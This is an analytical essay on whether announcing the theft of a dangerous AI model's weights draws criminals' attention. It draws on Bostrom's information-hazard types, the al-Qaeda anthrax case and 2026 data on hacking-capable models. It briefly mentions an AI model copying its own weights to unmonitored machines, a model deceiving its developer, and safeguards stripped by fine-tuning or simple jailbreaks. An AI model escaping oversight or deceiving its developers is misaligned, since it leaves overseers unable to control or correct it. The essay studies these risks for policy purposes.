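# Public Announcement of a Stolen Dangerous AI Model as an Attention Hazard

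## Stolen model weights and who can be told

A dangerous AI model, here, is one that would give substantial help with serious harm, such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. When somebody steals one, its developer and the government have to decide whom to tell. A public announcement warns people who may need to protect themselves, but it also reaches criminals and terrorists, who may learn from it that such a model exists, that a copy is outside the developer's control and that an intruder got in. The announcement may therefore be an attention hazard, a risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one already known.

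Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about stolen AI models in one place. Its premises come from separate debates over software security, terrorism and biological research. All of them depend on what a thief takes and who else could use it.

### What the thief takes

The thief takes the model's weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The developer stores the weights in files after training, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer.

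Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in data centres, notes that a competitor who obtains them can adapt the model or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost". The paper also explains that weights are hard to guard because, to serve customers, a developer has to place them on many machines, some of them rented or in shared buildings, where they stay unchanged across millions of requests.

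Theft of model weights is permanent. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. If the police seize one copy, they cannot show that it was the only one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that models with published weights have "no undo button", and the same is true of a stolen model once the thief passes it on. Websites that host AI models can take a copy down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still get the files from somebody who saved them.

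The developer also can't shut down a stolen copy. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines.

Some of a model's safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers, and a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get these. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the model. A thief can remove these by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Özcan and colleagues say the cost and effort are minimal, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

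One partial exception is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But filtering may also remove some useful abilities, and it helps little when the dangerous ability is the one the developer wanted.

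A stolen model is in some ways like an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The safety report treats the risks as similar, except that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a company does. Unlike publication, though, a theft at first gives the weights to only one party. What happens next depends on whether that party keeps the copy, sells it or posts it online, and on who comes looking for it.

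### Misuse and distillation

News reports also apply the word "theft" to unauthorised use of a model that stays on its developer's servers, as in the 2026 incident over access to Anthropic's model Mythos. An outsider might use an employee's password, for instance, or write prompts that get around the model's refusals. The harm can be serious, but the developer can cut off the outsider's access before telling anyone.

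Distillation is a different case, in which a company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The law and policy journal Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling the practice "theft via distillation".

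Distillation gives an imitator an approximation of the model rather than its weights, built from answers the original gave with its safeguards on. The imitator also needs access to the model's answers, so an unreleased model is largely out of reach. A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, including abilities that the developer blocks for ordinary customers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft in this strict sense as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one since, as of 6 December 2026. Related incidents have occurred. Intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions a former Google engineer, since convicted, who took thousands of pages of confidential AI documents to help China. The lack of confirmed cases is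 only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, since a victim may not know of a theft or may keep it quiet.

### An example and its parties

There is no real case to study, so I will use an invented one. Suppose a developer has trained a model but not yet released it. The model is better than any open-weight model at finding flaws in software, meaning mistakes that let an attacker break in.

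The developer's security staff discover that an intruder copied the weights some weeks ago. They do not know who the intruder is or whether anyone else has a copy. As far as anyone can tell, the stolen copy has not harmed anyone yet, and few people outside the company know that the model exists.

The thief could be almost anyone with the skill. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee says was written hastily, covers the possible motives. Selling public access to the stolen model is unlikely, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs. A stronger motive is to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work. Early access to an unreleased model is also valuable, especially if it speeds up the thief's own AI research. Activists might post the weights online out of principle, but a state would probably avoid doing so for diplomatic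 reasons. Banerjee also says the thief could be the model itself, copying its weights to unmonitored machines.

Other states matter because they might buy the stolen model or imitate the break-in. Banerjee suggests some might pay $100 million or more for a leading model, but doubts the price would stay that high if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. In the example, the stolen model is ahead of every open-weight one, so that doubt applies less.

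Non-state actors are criminal groups, terrorist groups and individuals acting alone, who lack a government's resources. A criminal group could use a flaw-finding model to break into companies and demand money. An individual could do the same on a smaller scale, or simply cause damage. Banerjee worries less about non-state actors than about states, and thinks it very unlikely that non-state actors could steal a leading model themselves. But they could buy a copy from the thief or download one that somebody had posted, if they knew to look. The thief learns little from an announcement, so the attention-hazard argument is mostly about these other people, who may not have heard that there is a copy to look for.

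Large defenders, such as cloud companies, big banks and the makers of widely used software, have security teams and contacts in government, and may hear of a threat privately. Small defenders, such as clinics, town councils and volunteer software projects, have few security staff and no place in confidential warning networks. They would most likely learn of the theft from the news or not at all.

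### Four choices after a theft

The developer can keep the theft secret from everyone outside the company. It can report the theft confidentially to government, which may then investigate or warn others. It can notify a limited circle, such as other AI developers and the companies whose software the model is best at attacking. Or the developer or a government can announce the theft publicly.

A developer can move along this list over time, but only toward wider disclosure, because it cannot take an announcement back. The middle choices also depend on channels that are still underdeveloped. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies have no established channels for coordinating their response to new risks, and only limited access to classified intelligence about threats. The industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents as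 the second-highest priority in AI security. A developer that wanted to warn a limited circle today might have to work out for itself whom to include.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Weight theft falls under one of those three, and in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, it counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The fourth category requires no harm, but it concerns a model that deceives its own developer, not a human intruder. A faster, 24-hour duty applies where lives are in imminent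 danger, but as worded it too covers only critical safety incidents. The developer in the example would therefore not have to report the theft. Even a billion dollars of damage might not create a duty to report, since the clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a criminal group might well steer the model by hand.

| State | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Law in effect | First anonymised summary |
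|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Already in force | From 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | From 2028 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | By 2029 |

The reports stay confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and similar exemptions appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed. Agencies may share the reports with other parts of government, but they publish only combined figures with the names removed. None of the reporting provisions requires developers to tell the public, though other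 laws, such as securities rules, may. All three texts forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so a company could violate that ban by publicly denying a theft, but not by saying nothing.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that an earlier version of the act covered theft of a model's weights if there was demonstrable evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened. The final version dropped this. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Arnold and Llerena argued that model theft should be reportable even when it has hurt nobody, because a government told only about disasters learns little that it would not have found out anyway. They would also let governments share what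 they learn with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public, though they accept that some true information is dangerous to spread.

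## What an attention hazard is and what an announcement reveals

An announcement of the theft could do harm even if everything in it were true. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), named this kind of problem and sorted it into types.

### Bostrom's types of hazard

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His definition excludes false information, although that can do harm too. An explainer written for Convergence Analysis stresses that something can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows, but there should be some specific reason to expect harm. The explainer suggests the weaker term "potential information hazard" when somebody only suspects there might be a risk, because otherwise "information hazard" would cover all of biology.

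Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can carry a risk. Four of them matter for a stolen model:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that a capable team needs. Sometimes the bare demonstration that something is possible is enough to help others repeat it.
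- An attention hazard, the type introduced earlier, needs no new information, since the ideas or data may already be "known".
- A signalling hazard comes from what a statement or action indirectly reveals about some hidden quality of the sender. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for instance, because working on it could make them look like cranks too.

Bostrom himself puts "known" in quotation marks. An idea is "known" in this sense if the public could have found it, even if some adversaries haven't. For example, a particular terrorist group may never notice an idea that has been in libraries for decades.

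Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard, for example, is the risk that an enemy becomes stronger by obtaining some information. An announcement that is an attention hazard because it draws attention to information can also be an enemy hazard if an enemy then obtains that information and becomes stronger.

Even if a theft announcement is clearly an attention hazard, that isn't yet a reason to keep quiet. Bostrom describes his paper as a catalogue, and does not estimate how common or serious the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He writes that anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to do both first. He also remarks that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire.

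### How attention helps an adversary

A group that wants to do harm has to work out which of countless methods would best serve its goals, which Bostrom calls a "vast search task". Most groups have few people and little money, so they can seriously investigate only a few methods. If a well-informed opponent publicly worries about one method, the group can skip much of the search.

The effect could be large. Suppose a group has fifty ideas for an attack, one of which is far deadlier than the rest, and can investigate only two. If it picks at random, it has a 4 percent chance of investigating the deadliest one. If officials' warnings let it cut the list to five, with the deadliest idea still on it, that chance rises to 40 percent. The group still knows no more about how to carry out the attack, so its chance of succeeding once it has chosen an idea stays the same.

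Bostrom's example is defence against viruses. If a country's experts talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at identifying their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker.

The details that make a warning about a stolen AI model useful to defenders can also make it useful to criminals. A clinic can do little if it hears only that somebody has stolen a model. It can do more if it hears that the model is good at breaking into a particular kind of medical records software, but a criminal group can use that information too.

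Bostrom argues that further discussion of an idea can add to the hazard even after the idea has been published, and suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one indicator of how much substance it has. A developer might announce a theft once, in careful language, but have no control over the weeks of news coverage that follow.

### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

The best-known evidence for this mechanism comes from al-Qaeda. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan began in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna describe their contents in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point.

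One file was a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to Atef on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, but that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make the weapons simply, from easily available materials.

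This fits Bostrom's definition closely. The idea was more than eighty years old and anyone could read about it, but by Zawahiri's account al-Qaeda's leaders had overlooked it. Once they noticed it, Zawahiri sent Atef a list of books and journal articles he wanted somebody to obtain, and in May 1999 the two men started a weapons programme.

Zawahiri didn't name the person who had drawn his attention. The usual candidate is William Cohen, then the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, a photograph of Cohen holding the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan, but the article describes him only as "possibly" the source.

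Cohen repeated the warning later that month. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997), he told reporters that chemical and biological weapons were "cheaper and easier to produce than nuclear weapons" and that terrorists could use them. This is close to what Zawahiri said he had heard. When a reporter asked for evidence that any specific group other than the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was trying to develop such weapons, Cohen had none that he could share.

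Cohen spoke publicly to announce an extra billion dollars to protect American troops, along with training for police and firefighters in 120 cities. He also hoped to educate "not just the American people but the world population" about the threat. If the usual account is right, his message also reached al-Qaeda.

The sugar may have added to the effect. Bostrom defines a separate type, the evocation hazard, for the risk that a vivid presentation sets off psychological reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not. A developer announcing a theft could at least avoid props and worst-case numbers.

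### What the case is evidence for

Al-Qaeda's interest may have had a different cause. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later wrote that the group became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If so, al-Qaeda might have pursued these weapons even without warnings from American officials.

The two explanations are compatible. Cohen showed reporters a photograph of the Tokyo attack at the November briefing, so al-Qaeda could have learned about the attack, or been reminded of it, partly from American warnings. Tenet was also describing interest in weapons of mass destruction in general, while Zawahiri was writing about particular kinds.

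The order of events also suggests that the warnings did not create al-Qaeda's wish for such weapons. Osama bin Laden said in 1998, some months before Zawahiri's message, that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, argues that this statement made the weapons a top priority for bin Laden's lieutenants. Zawahiri was therefore probably already looking for such a weapon. American warnings may have influenced which kind he chose, which is all that Bostrom's mechanism requires.

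The biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg goes further in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009), saying that "severely overheated" American discussion of bioterrorism "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. He thinks this scaremongering will deserve much of the blame if terrorists ever succeed with a biological weapon. The claim of provocation rests on one sentence in a message in which Zawahiri was explaining to a colleague why his side had started late. That sentence is good evidence that he believed the enemy had drawn his attention, but it can't establish what al-Qaeda would have done otherwise.

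The programme itself achieved little on a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, and al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. Rauf reported that he had failed to get either a disease-causing strain of anthrax or vaccines for the people who would handle it, and he complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion came in October 2001.

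The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn were unrelated to this programme. Peter Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the FBI eventually held an American government scientist solely responsible.

Experts disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to a biological weapon, though nobody on either side says that its programme killed anyone. Leitenberg calls the work "incompetent in the extreme" and says that al-Qaeda never obtained a dangerous strain. Mowatt-Larssen calls the project sophisticated and says that Zawahiri ran it personally. According to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, Mowatt-Larssen also says that al-Qaeda acquired deadly strains before September 2001 but had apparently not turned them into a weapon. An American commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme was further ahead than analysts had thought, but Leitenberg disputes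 its apparent claim that al-Qaeda had a dangerous strain.

The case therefore supports the claim that public concern can attract an adversary's attention, and gives some support to the claim that attention leads to attempts, but it doesn't show that attempts lead to harm. The warnings may even have wasted a little of al-Qaeda's time, since the group was much better at conventional attacks.

Zawahiri was attracted partly by the false idea that biological weapons were simple to make. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both found that they were not. Aum had scientists and far more money than al-Qaeda, and it too failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax. Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard covers only true information, but this standard example is partly one of exaggeration, which is also Leitenberg's main objection.

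An announcement that somebody had stolen a dangerous model could be accurate, in which case criminals who went looking for the model would be looking for something that exists and works. A capable model might also supply some of the expertise that Zawahiri hoped to get from a specialist. Bergen argues that terrorists' biological and chemical weapons have so far been crude because the barriers were high, and that AI may lower those barriers. So al-Qaeda's failure offers only limited reassurance about a stolen model.

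### Four statements in one announcement

Suppose the developer in the example announces in a short notice that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model, and that the company considers the theft serious because the model is very good at finding software flaws. A reader learns at least four things from the notice, and each carries a different kind of risk.

| What the reader learns | Type of hazard if it was not public before | When it would be an attention hazard instead |
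|---|---|---|
| A model with this capability exists | Idea hazard | The developer had already released or described the model |
| A copy is outside the developer's control | Data hazard, roughly | Reports of the theft, or the weights themselves, were already online |
| Somebody was able to take it | Signalling hazard and idea hazard | The break-in was already public |
| The developer thinks the model is dangerous | Signalling hazard | The developer had already published this assessment |

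Revealing that the capability exists is an idea hazard because it proves that a model can be trained to have it. Another company or a state could then train a similar model without looking for the stolen one.

The news that a copy has been stolen fits Bostrom's scheme least well. "Data hazard" is the nearest label because the news is a specific fact, but a would-be user learns only that a stolen copy exists, not where to find it. The risk would grow if the notice, or a later news story, named a seller or a website.

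Announcing the theft reveals that the developer's defences failed. This is a signalling hazard if the developer makes the announcement. If the government makes it, the term doesn't strictly apply because the developer is no longer the sender, but other intruders still learn of the failure. The announcement is also an idea hazard, because it shows that somebody can steal weights of this kind. Describing how the intruder got in would add a data hazard, but the developer can usually leave that out of a public notice.

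Of the things an announcement reveals, the developer's opinion of the model most resembles the warnings that Zawahiri described. The developer has tested the model and knows more about it than any outsider, so its alarm is good evidence that the model is worth having. Removing the word "dangerous" from the notice would help only a little, because a company that tells the whole world about a theft shows that it thinks the theft matters.

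This opinion may matter more to some groups than to others. Mowatt-Larssen argues that al-Qaeda's leaders chose weapons for their effect on particular targets rather than because they were easy to get, and says that Zawahiri cancelled a planned gas attack on the New York subway for "something better". A group like that would care most about how dangerous the model is. A criminal group that wants quick money might care more that a copy is available.

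Strictly, "attention hazard" applies only to the parts of an announcement that were already public. In the example there are hardly any, since few people outside the company know that the model exists. The term fits later news reports better, because they draw more attention to facts that the announcement has already made public. It would also fit much of the first announcement if the stolen model were already famous and widely used.

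The difference limits what the al-Qaeda case can prove. Zawahiri was responding to repeated warnings about an old, public idea. His message therefore applies directly to heavy coverage of a theft, or to the theft of a well-known model, but only by analogy to the first news of a secret model.

### The argument in numbered premises

The argument against announcing applies only to public announcements, so someone who accepts all of it could still favour a confidential warning.

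1. Non-state actors learn from the announcement that the capability exists and that a copy is outside the developer's control. This can be true only of those who had not already found out some other way.
2. More of them then try to get the stolen copy or something like it, and harm follows that would not have happened otherwise. Bostrom's search mechanism and Zawahiri's message support the first half of this premise, but neither supports the second half.
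3. The announcement marks the developer as breachable, meaning that an attacker with the right means can break in, and this encourages further attempts. This is an application of Bostrom's signalling hazard, and it could be true even if no terrorist or criminal ever looked for the stolen copy.
4. These costs exceed the benefits of warning the public and small defenders. Bostrom deliberately makes no such comparison. Leitenberg comes closer, since he thinks that American alarm about bioterrorism was "critically counterproductive", but he was judging warnings that he considered grossly exaggerated.

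If all four premises are true, neither the developer nor the government should announce the theft publicly.

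## Whether the announcement reveals a capability nobody knew of

According to Premise 1, non-state actors learn from an announcement that the capability exists and that a copy is outside the developer's control. By late 2026, anyone who followed the news already knew that AI models could find flaws in software and use them to break in. But they could not know that somebody had stolen a particular model unless word had leaked. An announcement may therefore reveal only the theft, and the two facts are not equally useful to a criminal.

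### What companies and governments already publish

AI companies advertise what their models can do. They usually release a new model with a launch post, benchmark scores and a system card, a document where they report its test results, often including results from tests of dangerous abilities.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. (An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break in.) Anthropic let only trusted defenders use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. For several months the ability was public knowledge, though hardly anyone could use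 it. If somebody had stolen the model's weights that May, announcing the theft would have told criminals little about what AI could do, but it would have alerted them to a possible way around Anthropic's restrictions.

In August, the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The warning told criminals what the model could do and roughly when they could download it, which is more useful to them than most theft announcements would be.

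Governments also publish test results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a British and American test of a model by Moonshot, another Chinese company. The testers used ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw to turn into a working exploit. Their chart compares several models, and a criminal could use it to choose between them.

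Outsiders can also roughly predict what AI models will soon be able to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the institute had warned that freely available models could soon hack about as well as Mythos. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3.

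### The distillation warning

The US government's September 2026 warning about distillation was also public. Its full text, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), is marked as shareable by anyone.

The agencies wrote that the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and produce, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through a gray market of resellers to get around regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies said this helped the companies develop their models faster and more cheaply.

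A criminal group would learn less from this than a company would, because distillation takes the money, hardware and staff to train a large model, and few criminal groups have these. Criminals would find it more useful to know that somebody has already done the work. Kimi K3's weights are public, and three American agencies say it was distilled partly from one of the best American models.

The agencies had good reason to publish the warning anyway, because distillation is ongoing and AI companies can make it less profitable by spotting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers they give them and sharing information with each other. These measures would not recover stolen weights, so the warning is a weak precedent for announcing a theft. But because of the warning, a theft announcement in December 2026 would not be the first public sign that the best models' abilities can spread.

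### What a stolen model adds to a free one

Criminals can already download a model that is good at hacking, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) revealed in its headline alone that the model had hacking skills before the reported cut.

Moonshot modestly reduced the hacking ability of its public Kimi model by removing hacking material from the training data. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the public version scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A thief who stole the unfiltered version would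 get a model that failed 9.5 percent of the test, half the public version's 19 percent.

Z.ai's safeguards on GLM-5.3 are weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so attackers can study it to find the flaw.

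Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure it for hacking alone. The most recent test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had models attack simulated computer networks.

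| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with a closed model from June 2026 |

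The gap seems to be somewhat wider for hacking than for general ability, though the tests differ too much for a precise comparison. It has also narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

If open models follow the same trend as closed ones but four to seven months later, AISI's doubling time implies that the best closed model can handle hacking tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best free one can. These comparisons use released models, however, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the unreleased stolen model in the example were three months from release, it would be seven to ten months ahead of the free models, and the ratio would be about 2.8 to 4.4. Even that may be too low, since the newest models have exceeded the trend.

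A model that leads on average can also do some tasks that the weaker model can't do at all. In the British and American test in July, testers set 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choosing, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so that result is closer to what a thief could achieve than to what a paying customer could. Someone who wanted to attack Chrome that month would therefore have had a strong reason to prefer a stolen model.

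For many other purposes, a free model would be more convenient than a stolen one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 3 terabytes even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A criminal who can't afford the hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, but a stolen model of that size would need private servers or a host willing to break the law.

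### Why public information can still be news

Many people who might misuse a model have never read a system card or the results of a government test. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that publicising even easily rediscovered information can be risky when the likely bad actors are many and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have found it on their own. They argue that people can share such information when the likely bad actors are few and highly sophisticated, since those actors probably have it already or will soon find it, and good actors may benefit.

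Hacking attracts many unsophisticated people and needs little equipment. Lewis and colleagues note that one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, whereas nobody without the resources of a state could make nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge. Suppose that 10,000 people would misuse a strong hacking model if they knew about it, and that 9,000 of them already know. An announcement that reached the rest would still lead 1,000 more people to misuse it.

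Those 1,000 would probably be less dangerous than average. Someone who has missed a year of headlines about AI and hacking may not be good at finding a stolen copy and getting it to run. But Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for whatever else limits a malicious actor, and once such people have a model that writes exploits, it can substitute for years of training.

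One of their cases shows how much "easy to discover" depends on who is looking. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox, which raised the fear that somebody might do the same with smallpox. Other scientists at the same institution thought the result was predictable. Perhaps a specialist in pox viruses could have predicted it, but that doesn't mean a terrorist group would have thought of it. Similarly, AISI's staff could see in June that free hacking models were coming, but a petty criminal might have had no idea.

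Lewis and colleagues also cite Japan, which began a biological weapons programme after Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Japan took the renunciation as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, much as al-Qaeda's leaders noticed what worried their opponents seventy years later. Announcing a model's theft could have this effect even if the model is already famous, because it shows that the developer is worried about this one in particular.

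Their paper also suggests a useful standard, that information is highly hazardous if it provides significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. Widely available models that can be used for hacking now include Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. An announcement that led a criminal to a model no better at hacking than these would add little capacity for harm.

### What the first atomic bombs proved

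The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a demonstration that helped rivals. When the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, every government learned that such a weapon worked.

When the bombing of Hiroshima was announced, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recording their conversations with hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime nuclear research, at first doubted the news. That evening he suggested that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture that had a roughly correct explanation and a far smaller figure. He had seen some newspaper reports by then, but the fact that an aeroplane had carried a working bomb was already a strong hint that his first figure was too high.

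The Soviet case is harder to interpret. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Spies, including Klaus Fuchs at the Los Alamos laboratory, later passed on details of the American design. Soviet leaders therefore learned little from Hiroshima that their agents had not already reported. Yet Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after the bombing, when he set up a special committee on 20 August 1945.

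The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed the American design closely. The historian David Holloway cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, so the stolen details saved perhaps two or three years. It is harder to estimate how much time the demonstration saved. It seems mainly to have made Soviet leaders take more seriously something they had already heard about, so it was closer to an attention hazard than to an idea hazard.

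Something similar may have happened with AI in 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had expected the ability to spread anyway because models were improving fast. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-year Z.ai had also distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The announcement alone probably explains little of Z.ai's speed.

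The atomic bomb is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it first appears, because the premise is about non-state actors. About ten countries have built nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group has. Proof that a dangerous model can be trained is likewise most useful to companies and states that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training another. A criminal group can do little with that proof, but it can use a copy of the finished model. The bomb's history has no equivalent, since nobody could duplicate a finished bomb for the price of a hard drive. For non-state actors, then, the news that a copy has been stolen matters much more than the news that the capability exists.

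### Four kinds of stolen model

When a developer has advertised a model but restricted access to it, as with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, announcing its theft reveals the theft but not the capability. The earlier publicity makes that news more valuable to criminals, who have spent months reading about a model they could not get. Outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos that year, which shows that a restricted model can attract people.

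The premise holds most fully for a secret model like the one in the example. Readers learn that there is a model more capable than any they can download, and that somebody has a copy. But people who follow the field would have expected such a model before long, so they mainly learn that the capability has arrived early. The developer could reveal less by saying only that someone had stolen an unreleased model, without mentioning what it is good at, but defenders would then learn less too.

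Suppose the stolen model is already on sale as a general assistant but could also give serious help with a biological weapon. The developer blocks requests for such help and has never disclosed the ability. Whether an announcement reveals it depends on the wording. If the developer says only that the model's weights were stolen, readers don't learn of the ability. If the developer explains that the model is a biological danger, they do, and some may try to get the same help from the version still on sale.

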